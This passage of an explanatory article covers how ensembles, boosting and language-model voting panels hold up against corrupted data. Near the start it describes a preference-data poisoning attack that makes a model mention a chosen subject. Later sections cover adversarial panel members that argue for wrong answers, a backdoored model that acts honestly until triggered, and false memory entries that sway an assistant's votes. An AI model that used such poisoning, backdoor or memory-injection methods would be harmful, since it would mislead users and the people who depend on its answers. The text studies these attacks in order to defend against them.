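A smaller experiment suggests that partitioning can help even when no certificate applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, which record which answers people prefer, to make a language model with about a billion parameters mention a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 37.1% of the time against a single model, but 3.0% against a vote of 20 members trained on separate partitions. For Trump, the rates were 47.0% and 1.9%.

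If the poison was spread evenly, every member trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so the certificates cannot explain the result. But each member got only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may have been too few to learn from. The comparison is with a single model trained on all the data, so it does not show how much the vote added to this effect.

### Rules that expect adversarial members

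An owner can also assume from the start that some members are adversarial and choose a combining rule accordingly. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) study members that each report yes or no. The honest members are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The adversarial members have access to the true answer and all the honest reports, and they can coordinate. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the rule's expected loss minus that of an ideal rule designed with knowledge of which members are honest and how their errors are correlated.

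Without adversaries, the best rule for making a yes-or-no decision is to follow one member at random. When errors are correlated, a majority vote can err up to twice as often as a random member. When the output may be a probability and the loss is absolute error, the best rule is to take the plain average of the members' reports.

With k adversaries, the best rule for estimating a probability is the truncated mean, which discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If six of ten filters report "spam" and two of the ten may be adversaries, the rule discards two "spam" reports and two "not spam" reports. Four of the remaining six reports are "spam", so the estimate is 67%. For a yes-or-no decision, the best rule picks one of the remaining reports at random and follows it.

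The guarantee weakens slowly at first. Suppose both answers are equally common and honest members are right 90% of the time. By Guo and Kong's formula, the worst-case regret is about 11% when a tenth of the members are hostile, 13% when a fifth are, and 30% when two fifths are. If the hostile share exceeds a limit that depends on the members' accuracy, the best rule is to ignore the reports. The owner must also guess k, and the regret grows in proportion to the error in that guess.

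These results hold only when all members are of equal quality. If one member might know the answer while all the others know nothing, a single adversary can defeat any rule for combining their reports on a yes-or-no question by claiming to be certain of the opposite answer. Nothing in the reports shows which of the two confident members is honest.

Guo and Kong tested several rules on 100 networks that judged whether a CIFAR-10 image belonged to one chosen class, such as cats. Each network had trained on 20,000 of the 50,000 images, and they averaged about 85% accuracy. Guo and Kong then added adversaries that always contradicted the majority of the honest networks. The majority vote and the randomized version of the truncated mean were both about 96% accurate, while picking a random network did badly and got worse as more adversaries were added.

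The vote did well because the honest networks usually agreed by a wide margin. If 85 of 100 are right about an image, it takes more than 70 adversaries to outvote them. With 50 adversaries, a random member would be right only about 58% of the time, so the vote would beat its average member by almost 40 points. Following a random member is the best rule in the worst case, because errors can be correlated, but here it would have been much less accurate than voting.

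The adversaries in this experiment changed the networks' answers, not their training data, so the number of affected networks was fixed in advance. Data poisoning would not have been limited to that number. Each network trained on 40% of the images, so about 40 of the 100 networks would have trained on any one poisoned image, and about 64 would have trained on at least one of two.

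## What does corrupted data do to boosting?

Boosting gives more weight to examples that earlier members got wrong, so examples with false labels can gain influence as training goes on. Random label errors, however rare, reduce AdaBoost and many related methods to the accuracy of a coin toss on data designed to show this weakness. Boosters that limit the weight of each example can withstand a small share of examples chosen by an attacker.

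### How weak members make a strong vote

A weak learner's advantage, γ, is the margin by which its models reliably beat chance. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) gives the standard definition. If some rule in a given set labels all the data correctly, the weak learner must return a model with an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ, however common or rare each kind of example is.

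AdaBoost uses this freedom to change how much each example counts. It gives each of the m training examples a starting weight of 1/m, and then repeats three steps:

1. Train a member on the weighted examples. Its weighted error, ε, is the total weight of the examples it misclassifies.
2. Give the member a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
3. Multiply the weights of the misclassified examples by e^α and all other weights by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

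Suppose the email provider boosts on ten messages and the first filter misclassifies three. Its weighted error is 0.3, so its vote is 0.42. The weight of each misclassified message rises from 0.1 to 0.153, and the weight of each other message falls to 0.065. These weights sum to 0.917, and dividing by that sum gives 1/6 for each misclassified message and 1/14 for each of the rest. The three misclassified messages together have half of the total weight. The first filter would do no better than chance on the new weights, so the second has to learn something different.

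The sum before rescaling is always 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is below 1 unless ε is exactly one half. After T rounds, the final vote satisfies

training error ≤ the product of all T sums ≤ e^(−2γ²T).

The product equals the average of e^(−lead) over the training examples, where an example's lead is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it. Because e^(−lead) is at least 1 on every example the vote gets wrong and is never negative, its average cannot be smaller than the vote's error rate on the training set. If every member has a weighted error of 30%, the product falls below one in 1,000 after 80 rounds, so the vote makes no errors on a training set of 1,000 messages. If every member has a weighted error of 45%, this takes about 1,400 rounds.

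The guarantee applies to the labels in the training set, whether or not they are true. If the weak learner can keep its advantage on poisoned data, AdaBoost will eventually reproduce every false label. No weak learner can do this if the same message appears twice with opposite labels, because AdaBoost could put half of the weight on each copy, and then every model would have an error of 50%. Da Cunha and colleagues note that AdaBoost and its usual variants rely heavily on some rule fitting the data perfectly, which is rarely possible with real data.

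### Why the average member is a poor yardstick

In bagging, every member learns the same task from similar data, so its accuracy on that task is a fair measure of its quality. A boosted member learns a reweighted task and may be poor at the original one. In the example with ten messages, suppose the second filter gets the three heavy messages right but misclassifies six of the other seven. Its weighted error is 6/14, or 43%, which is better than chance, although it misclassifies 60% of the messages.

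A boosted vote should therefore be much more accurate than its average member, and this is little evidence that the data are clean. The factor-of-two bound on a vote's error is also of little use here, because it allows the vote to err on 90% of inputs if the average member errs on 45%. A more useful comparison is between the boosted ensemble and the same method trained on clean data, or a single model trained on the original, unweighted examples.

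### How a wrong label gains weight

When a member misclassifies an example, AdaBoost multiplies the example's weight by 1/(2ε) after rescaling, or by 5/3 if the weighted error is 30%. Suppose that one of 1,000 messages is an obvious advertisement that someone has labelled "not spam". Every sensible filter disagrees with the label, so the message's weight grows in each round:

| Rounds completed | Weight of the mislabelled message |
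|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 16.5% |
| 12 | 45.9% |

The 13th filter can't have a weighted error of 30% unless it gives the mislabelled message its false label, because that message holds almost half of the weight. To do so, it may have to misclassify many correctly labelled messages. In bagging, a poisoned example can appear in most members' training samples, but on average it has no more weight than a clean one.

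Dietterich (1999) measured this effect in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. On one dataset with 2,800 training examples, 560 of them (20%) mislabelled at random, the mislabelled examples soon held about half of AdaBoost's total weight. The individual trees had error rates of around 45% on the test data. Some of that error arose because 20% of the test labels were also wrong, but the trees were still close to guessing.

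Across 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was the best method. It was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 datasets and never significantly less accurate, and it beat bagging on eight and lost on one. Dietterich then chose nine datasets on which at least two of the methods had differed significantly, and added random label errors to them. The table shows the number of significant wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

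| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging | Bagging against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses | 4 wins, 0 losses |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses | 1 win, 5 losses | 6 wins, 0 losses |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses | 1 win, 6 losses | 5 wins, 0 losses |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses | 0 wins, 6 losses | 7 wins, 0 losses |

Making 5% of the labels false was enough to turn AdaBoost's advantage over bagging into a clear disadvantage. Dietterich warns that the significance test gives false positives more often than it should, but the pattern is too consistent to be the result of those errors.

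Bagging improved relative to the single tree as the noise increased. Dietterich suggests this happened because each resample leaves out some of the mislabelled examples, so the trees make different mistakes and the vote can correct them. The experiments fit this explanation but did not test it directly.

### Random errors that defeat AdaBoost

Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that no gentler weighting rule solves this problem if the loss it minimizes is convex and meets a few mild conditions. AdaBoost in effect minimizes the average of e^(−lead), which grows extremely fast when the vote is confidently wrong. The proof also covers convex losses that grow more slowly, including those used by LogitBoost and MadaBoost.

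The proof uses only four training examples, two of them identical. Each example consists of two numbers, and its true class is always "positive". Random noise flips each label with the same probability. The ensemble has only two members, one for each number. A member's output is the number itself, so a positive number favours the positive class, and a larger one favours it more strongly. The booster chooses a weight for each member and adds up the weighted outputs.

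Suppose the booster uses AdaBoost's loss and 10% of the labels are flipped. For one version of the four examples, the loss is lowest when the two weights are about 1.27 and 2.01, which gives these scores:

| Example | First number | Second number | Copies | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.27 | right |
| "Puller" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.57 | right |
| "Penalizer" | 0.05 | −0.05 | 2 | −0.04 | wrong |

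The booster gets half of the examples wrong, although it could get them all right by using the first number alone. On clean data, it could keep increasing the first weight. With noise, doing so greatly increases the loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. Raising a penalizer's score to 1 with the first number alone would take a weight of 20, and the loss on each flipped copy would then be e^20, or about 485 million.

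Increasing the second weight lowers the average loss further, because it raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's and doesn't change the large-margin example's score. The resulting average loss is 0.839, compared with 0.866 for the best vote that uses only the first number. A lower loss has again led to worse decisions, as can happen when an ensemble averages probabilities.

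The combined vote is also less accurate than its average member. The first member is right on all four examples. The second is wrong on both penalizers, right on the puller and undecided on the large-margin example. If the undecided case counts as half an error, the members' error rates are 0% and 62.5%, which average 31%, while the vote's is 50%. Weighting the members as the vote does raises their average to 38%, still well below 50%. This happens without an attacker choosing which labels to flip, although the examples themselves were carefully chosen.

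Long and Servedio proved that for every convex loss of this kind and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, some set of four examples produces the same failure. Stopping early does not help, because if the four points are rotated suitably, the booster reaches the bad solution in its first round. Limiting the total size of the weights in advance does not help either, because a similar dataset pushes the error rate as close to 50% as desired.

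They also tested members that answer only yes or no. Each of their 100 datasets had 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A quarter of the examples were large-margin examples, on which all 21 features matched the true class. Another quarter were pullers, on which only the first 11 features matched it. The other half were penalizers, on which five of the first 11 features and six of the last ten matched it. At least 11 of the 21 features were therefore right on every example, so an equal vote of all 21 always gives the true class.

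After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The noise and the pullers push the boosters towards relying on the first 11 features alone. An equal vote of those 11 would get every penalizer wrong by six votes to five, for an error rate of 50% on the true labels, although each feature's own error rate is only about 27%. Fifty percent is the highest error rate Bax's formula allows for 11 members with this average error. The boosters did not reach it, but AdaBoost still did worse than any one of the 11 features would have done alone, since a single feature's error on the noisy labels is about 32%.

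### Is the loss or the model to blame?

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the failure comes from using a linear model, meaning a weighted sum of the members' outputs with the same weights for every input. Many papers had taken the negative result to mean that noise makes boosting with convex losses fail in general. The paper also extends that result to losses that treat the two classes differently, for which the error can exceed 50%.

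To show this, they built ModaBoost, a booster that can train several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, it fell to 50% accuracy with a linear model but made no errors on the true labels with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. A tree makes a separate prediction for each group of inputs, so a high-loss error on the large-margin example does not affect its decision about the penalizers. As long as noise flips fewer than half of the labels in each group, the majority label is still correct.

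This test is easy for a tree because the true class is always positive, so a tree with no splits can classify every input correctly. The analysis also assumes that the training data cover every possible input, with the same share of false labels everywhere. In practice, a branch may contain only a few training examples, and most of their labels can be false. In the published version of the work, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) again blame the linear model, not the loss or the algorithm.

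The reply is convincing about convex losses but less reassuring about AdaBoost as people normally use it. Dietterich used trees as the ensemble's members, but AdaBoost still combined them in a single weighted vote, and label noise seriously reduced its accuracy. ModaBoost avoids this problem by growing one tree instead of adding up the votes of many.

Long and Servedio had themselves pointed to boosters that avoid this problem. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) arrange the ensemble's members in a branching program, which is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. Their method tolerates random label errors at any rate below 50% and brings the error close to the noise rate, so with 10% of labels flipped, its error can approach 10%. They also proved that no efficient booster can guarantee a lower error without using details of how its weak learner works.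 The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Another option is to use a non-convex loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a booster with such a loss, withstood random label errors.

### Limiting the weight of each example

Random errors affect all kinds of examples equally often. In the malicious-noise model, by contrast, an attacker gets to replace each training example with probability η and can choose both the new input and its label. AdaBoost has no useful guarantee against this attack because it doesn't limit how much weight the replaced examples can gain.

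*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) gives a simple example of how limiting the weight of each training example protects boosting from corrupted data. Suppose a weak learner works as long as no more than 10% of its data is bad, and an attacker has replaced 1% of the m training examples. If the booster gives individual examples a weight of 20/m, the bad ones could make up 20% of the weak learner's weighted data. If no example's weight can exceed 10/m, the bad ones can never make up more than 10%, so the weak learner keeps its advantage over random guessing in every round.

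Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces such a limit. It starts every example at a raw weight of 1. It lowers an example's raw weight when the members have done better on that example than a small target, but never raises it above 1, however often the members fail. It stops once the average raw weight drops below κ, the training error the user will accept. Rescaling therefore never gives an example a weight above 1/(κm), which is 10/m if κ is 10%.

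The limit on weights makes training slower. For a training error of 10% and an advantage of 0.2, Servedio's bound for SmoothBoost allows up to 560 rounds, while AdaBoost needs at most 29 on clean data. The limit also means accepting errors on some training examples. To reach a training error of 1%, SmoothBoost must allow weights of up to 100/m, and then the same 1% of bad examples could make up all of the weighted data given to the weak learner.

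The amount of malicious noise that SmoothBoost tolerates depends on the weak learner. Servedio calculated this amount for linear rules, which classify an input by whether a weighted sum of its numbers is positive. It is proportional to the target error times the relative margin, which measures how clearly the true rule separates the two classes. With a target error of 10% and a relative margin of 0.5, the proof covers malicious noise in only about 0.16% of the examples. On most such problems, no learner that gives a fixed answer to each input can guarantee an error of 10% once more than 9.1% of the examples are malicious. Servedio also proved that no booster with the same guarantees could set a substantially lower limit on the weights.

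Data poisoning can be harder to withstand than malicious noise, because the poisoner may be able to choose which examples to corrupt. In this setting, called nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and then picks a share η of it to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that any efficient method that withstands malicious noise under every input distribution can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at the same noise rate. The conversion raises the error from ε to about ε(1 − η) + η. For example, if smooth boosting achieves 10% error with 1% malicious noise, the converted method achieves about 11% error with 1% nasty noise.

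### False labels concentrated on some inputs

Labelling errors are often more common on some inputs than on others. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten "e" that people easily mistake for an "a". Under Massart noise, each input has its own probability of a false label. An adversary may choose these probabilities, but none can exceed a limit η that is below 50%.

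Capping the weights is not enough here. Suppose an input's label is false 30% of the time, and the members agree on the correct class. The booster then lowers the weight of only the correctly labelled copies, until the falsely labelled copies outweigh them in the weak learner's training data. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this by setting aside all copies of such an input, whether their labels are true or false, once the members' combined score for it is large enough. The booster returns these inputs to training if the current vote makes too many errors on them.

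Their method works for any η below 50% and reaches an error close to η on the noisy labels. This can be much worse than the best possible result. If 1% of messages have a 30% chance of a false label and all others have correct labels, a perfect filter disagrees with only 0.3% of the labels, but the booster's error is only guaranteed to be at most about 30%. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that efficient boosters with no knowledge of their weak learner cannot guarantee a substantially lower error, even when very few labels are false.

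The Massart noise model also does not cover the most effective kind of targeted poisoning. If a spammer gets most copies of a newsletter labelled "not spam", that newsletter's chance of having a false label is above 50%, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Boosting without assumptions about the data

Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about where errors come from or how many there are. It guarantees only that the final classifier will do almost as well on the given data as the best rule in a reference set. But it needs a stronger weak learner, whose advantage over chance must be at least a fixed fraction of the best rule's, minus a small allowance. If the best rule has an error of 10%, it beats chance by 40 percentage points. With a fraction of one fifth, the weak learner must beat chance by about 8 points, so its error can be at most about 42%.

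To get a final error within ε of the best rule's, earlier efficient methods needed an amount of labelled data that grew at least as fast as 1/ε³, unless they also had unlabelled data. The algorithm by da Cunha and colleagues needs an amount that grows only as about 1/ε², which is close to the minimum, so halving ε requires about four times as much data instead of at least eight times. An algorithm from 2025 already needed equally little data, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of examples. The new algorithm's running time grows only as a power of that number if everything else stays fixed, but the power can be very large. If the weak learner trains on 100 examples at a time, the bound on the number of times the algorithm calls it grows as the 103rd power of the size of the training set.

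The guarantee for agnostic boosting holds at any corruption rate, but it weakens as corruption increases. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of the labels. The true rule now disagrees with 10% of the data, so the guarantee allows the booster to return any rule that disagrees with about 10%. If that rule disagrees with the data on different examples from the ones the attacker flipped, it gets about 20% of the true labels wrong.

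*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot avoid this doubling, but one that may answer at random can. Suppose a single newsletter makes up 20% of all mail and the attacker flips the labels on half of its copies. Both labels are then equally common, so the data doesn't show which is true. A classifier that gives every copy the same label may be wrong on all 20% of the mail, while one that tosses a coin for each copy is wrong on only 10% on average. The table gives the lowest errors that any learner can guarantee in general when the attacker controls 10% of the data, however much data there is.

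| What the attacker can do | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random 10% of examples (malicious noise) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose which 10% to replace (nasty noise) | 20% | 15% |
| Choose which 10% of labels to flip | 20% | 10% |

Blanc's learner for the first two cases builds many small majority votes, each among at most seven rules, and answers each input using one of these votes chosen at random. It needs a procedure that can find the best-fitting rule in the reference set, so it is not a booster for weak learners. When no single input is common, a fixed classifier can achieve almost the same error as this randomized learner.

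## Does the assumption hold for panels of language models?

In several 2026 tests without attackers, panels of different language models that voted on answers were more accurate than their average member but less accurate than their best one. The models share many mistakes, which limits how much voting can improve accuracy, however many models vote. A panel can do worse than its average member when adversaries make up most of the panel, or when false entries in a shared memory affect most of the answers.

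### Asking one model several times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on each try. The simplest panel consists of several answers from one model to the same question, and the panel's vote is the most common answer. No answer is expected to be better than another, so the average member's accuracy is the model's accuracy on a single try, and there is no better member to compare the vote with.

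As the number of tries grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, as it does with independently trained members. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions where that answer is right and can reduce it on the rest.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from two answers per question to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, at least one of the 30 answers was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a single answer, but voting provides no way to identify the right one.

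They also proved a limit on how much voting can change accuracy when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the model is right on a question with probability p, a very large vote gains 1 − p when p is above one half and loses p when it is below. Either way, the change is at most 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all questions gives

gain or loss ≤ 2 × a × (1 − a) × (1 − ρ),

where a is the accuracy of a single answer and ρ is the correlation between two tries being right. The correlation comes from the questions, because some are easy for the model and others are hard. It averaged 0.78 in these tests. For a model that is right half the time, voting could then change accuracy by at most 11 points. The actual gains were on average only about a tenth to a fifth of the limit.

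Most of the models had to give their answer before explaining it. Two models reasoned first anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting over 30 answers. The changes for the others ranged from −1.0 to +1.0 points, so voting made some slightly worse. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the larger gains are probably a better guide to current practice. Making the answers more random did not help. One model's answers became more varied, but the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

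### Votes among different models

The other common kind of panel consists of several models, each asked once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote got 84.3% right, almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%, and was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true in comparison with the best model.

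Fortuna and Bertalanič also had five different models vote. They used half of the questions to choose the best combination of five and the other half to test it. A second panel had five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three models discuss whether claims were true and then vote.

| Panel | Average member | Vote | Best member |
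|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Best combination of five models | 61.0% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 31.9% | 39.8% | about 42% |
| Three models, true-or-false claims | about 70% | 73.4% | 74.4% |

The 70% is an estimate from how often each model supported the right side during the discussions.

In every row, the vote is more accurate than its average member but never more accurate than its best. Comparing the vote with the average can make a panel that includes weak models look better than it is. The vote in the second row is 22 points more accurate than its average member, but that is the expected gain over picking a member at random, which nobody would do if they knew that one member was 87% accurate.

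Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared votes only with their best member. He tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the best of the three on an easy mix of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder set. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Votes among three different models of similar accuracy were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best single model. Using different models seems to help most when it does not require adding weaker ones.

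### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Large language models train on many of the same websites, books and code, and some also train on the output of other models. If many pages repeat a misconception, every model that trains on those pages can pick it up, even if the developers never worked together.

In the Colombian study, models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. This agreement matters because wrong answers rarely win a vote when they are split among different options.

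This does not prove that shared training data is the cause. An attractive wrong option or a bad question can also mislead models that share no training data. Some of the hardest questions in the study, for example, referred to a document the models did not have.

The study also grouped models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups matched accuracy more closely than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly because two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree or disagree. Two models that are 90.5% and 86.9% accurate must agree on at least 77% of questions, while models that are 90.5% and 57.7% accurate can agree on at most 67%. The grouping is therefore weak evidence on whether shared training causes shared mistakes.

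A direct test of whether varied training prevents joint failure would need to know what each model trained on, which developers rarely publish in full. Researchers have used substitutes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used 15 open models from five families and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same one at a rate of

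p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each accept 25% of false claims, the figure rises to 11.1%, so a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a lower correlation.

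The measured benefit of choosing models from different families was also small. It made errors less correlated but did not reliably make shared errors rarer. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, shared errors were slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

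Tieman and Markou measured how much 38 models differed in their writing. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and checked how well each pair's answers compressed together, which shows how much structure they share. They then corrected for length and character frequency. Pairs that differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and differences in meaning.

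They found that panels chosen for this variety give fewer wrong answers than another kind of panel, but this finding does not compare a panel's vote with its members' individual answers. Tieman and Markou suspect that the models differ so little because their training data and methods are similar, but they did not test this.

### Questions that every model misses

Chen also measured how often every model in a panel misses the same question. He gave 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models missed the same 17 questions, or 5.2%. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

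Neither a vote nor a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question, can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. At least one of these 67 models was right on 94.8% of the questions, so that is the highest accuracy either method could reach. The best single model reached 83.6%, so neither method could beat it by more than 11.2 points.

The best model's accuracy is surprisingly low, given that reasoning models were already scoring well above 90% on MATH-500 in 2025. The automatic grader may have marked correct answers wrong on some of the 17 questions. Chen had replaced an earlier grader that got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points.

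The share of questions that every model misses also depends on the format. On 79 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options, 10 of the 79 were missed by every model. Multiple choice hides joint failure because some model will probably guess right. If 20 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only 0.3% of the time.

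Questions that every model misses limit the gain from voting, but they cannot make the vote worse than its average member, which is wrong on them too. A panel with no such questions can have a worse vote than a panel with many. Suppose three models face four equally common kinds of question:

| Models that are wrong on each kind | All wrong | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C; only A; only B; only C | 25% | 25% |
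| A and B; A and C; B and C; none | 0% | 75% |

In both rows, every model errs on half of the questions and any two err together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. In the first row the vote is 25 percentage points more accurate than the average member, and in the second it is 25 points less accurate, so pairwise correlations do not determine whether voting helps. Chen proved more generally that they do not determine how often a panel of three or more models fails together.

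### The error floor

If members' errors were independent and each member were right more often than not, the vote of a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. Shared causes of error prevent this. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that, as the panel grows, the vote's error rate approaches a floor equal to the chance that a shared cause pushes the panel's accuracy below one half.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this floor for one simple model of shared difficulty. On each question, every language model gets a hidden score that is partly common to all of them and partly its own. Both parts follow a bell curve, and a language model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. In a very large panel the individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong exactly when the common part alone is low enough to put the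 typical score below the threshold. This happens with probability

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r),

where e is each member's error rate, r is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If every member errs 20% of the time, the floor is 3.0% when r is 0.2, 11.7% when r is 0.5 and 17.3% when r is 0.8. Within this model, no other way of combining the answers can do better.

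Because this formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly along a bell curve, its floor is always below the average member's error rate, so a very large vote is still more accurate than its average member. Real panels do not fit this assumption perfectly. Chen fitted a statistical model of the same kind to his 67 language models, and it predicted that they would all miss the same 2.1% of the MATH-500 questions, less than half the share he observed. Allowing a separate correlation for every pair of language models raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

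A shared cause can also put the vote's error floor above the average member's error rate. Suppose a common misconception affects 10% of questions. Each member is independently wrong 60% of the time on those questions and 1% of the time on all others. The average member errs on 6.9% of questions, but a very large vote errs on 10%. If the misconception instead made every member wrong on those 10%, the average member would err on 10.9% of questions and the vote, still at 10%, would again be slightly better. As with poison, the vote does worse than its average member when a shared cause misleads most members but not all.

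### Adversarial members

Stan and Napoletano also tested panels in which one or two of the three members were adversaries. In the synthetic version, a program changed an adversary's contributions so that they always supported a wrong answer. In the live version, the adversary was a language model instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows the vote's accuracy.

| Test | No adversaries | One of three | Two of three |
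|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims, synthetic | 73.4% | 58.1% | 16.3% |
| True-or-false claims, live | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Medical research questions, live | 61.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| General knowledge, live | 77.0% | 67.1% | 43.3% |

With one synthetic adversary, two members are right about 70% of the time and the third never is, so the average member is about 47% accurate. The council's vote is still more accurate, at 58.1%. If each member has one vote, the majority is right only when both honest members are, which would happen 49% of the time if they were independent. The council did better than that, probably because honest models tend to be right about the same claims. Correlation usually limits the gain from voting, but here it helps the honest members outvote the adversary.

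With two synthetic adversaries, the vote is only 16.3% accurate, below the average member's accuracy of about 23%. If each member had cast one vote, the result would have been wrong every time. It was sometimes right probably because the count included every statement of support during the discussion, so an honest member who spoke more often had more influence.

The live results are harder to compare with the average member. The adversaries supported the right answer roughly 18% to 24% of the time, and the honest members 55% to 66%. Some honest members had changed their answers after the adversaries gave their arguments. With one adversary, these ranges put the average member's accuracy between 43% and 52%, below the vote's 57.3% on true-or-false claims. With two adversaries, the average is between 30% and 38%, so the vote's 36.9% could be above or below it.

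Stan and Napoletano's proposed defence uses about 25 questions with known answers to estimate how reliable each member is. If a member is usually wrong, its support for an answer counts as evidence for the opposite answer. With two synthetic adversaries, this raised accuracy to 91.5%, because the right answer can be inferred from a member that is always wrong.

The defence fails if the adversaries behave honestly while it is learning. In a live test of this kind, its accuracy was about 17%, compared with 37% for the plain vote. A model with a backdoor would pose the same problem, since it can answer normally until an input contains the trigger.

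### When wording splits the vote

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, studied assistants that save information from past conversations and look it up later. A user may be able to get a false entry into such an assistant's memory. This does not change any training data, but it can affect a vote in much the same way.

The experiment used 15 questions about an invented company's policies. The assistant answered each question five times, each time using five entries drawn at random from a memory of ten genuine entries and one false one. A vote then chose among the five answers.

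When the vote counted answers by their exact wording, the false claim won in 14 of the 15 cases. Answers based on the false entry repeated the claim in similar words, while the others were mostly different ways of saying "I don't know", so two identical false answers could beat three honest ones. When the language model that had written the answers also sorted them by meaning, the false claim won in only two cases. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and in a larger test of 450 trials the false claim won 37.8% of the time when the vote counted meanings. Sharma did not repeat the count by wording in the larger test.

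Vote splitting of this kind can break the rule that a vote is wrong at most twice as often as its average member, because the proof assumes that all right answers count towards the same total. If 98 of 100 answers are right but each is worded differently, two identical wrong answers win. The average member is then wrong 2% of the time and the vote 100% of the time, or 50 times as often, and the ratio can be higher with more answers. Sharma's experiment shows how the splitting works but does not break the rule for accuracy, because "I don't know" is not a right answer either.

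Counting answers by meaning solves this problem, but the vote still fails once most of the answers draw on false entries. The next table shows the chance that an answer draws on at least one false entry, and how often the false claim won the vote in 450 trials.

| False entries | Genuine entries | Answers that draw on a false entry | Vote repeats the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45.5% | 37.8% |
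| 2 | 10 | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 80.4% | 92.7% |

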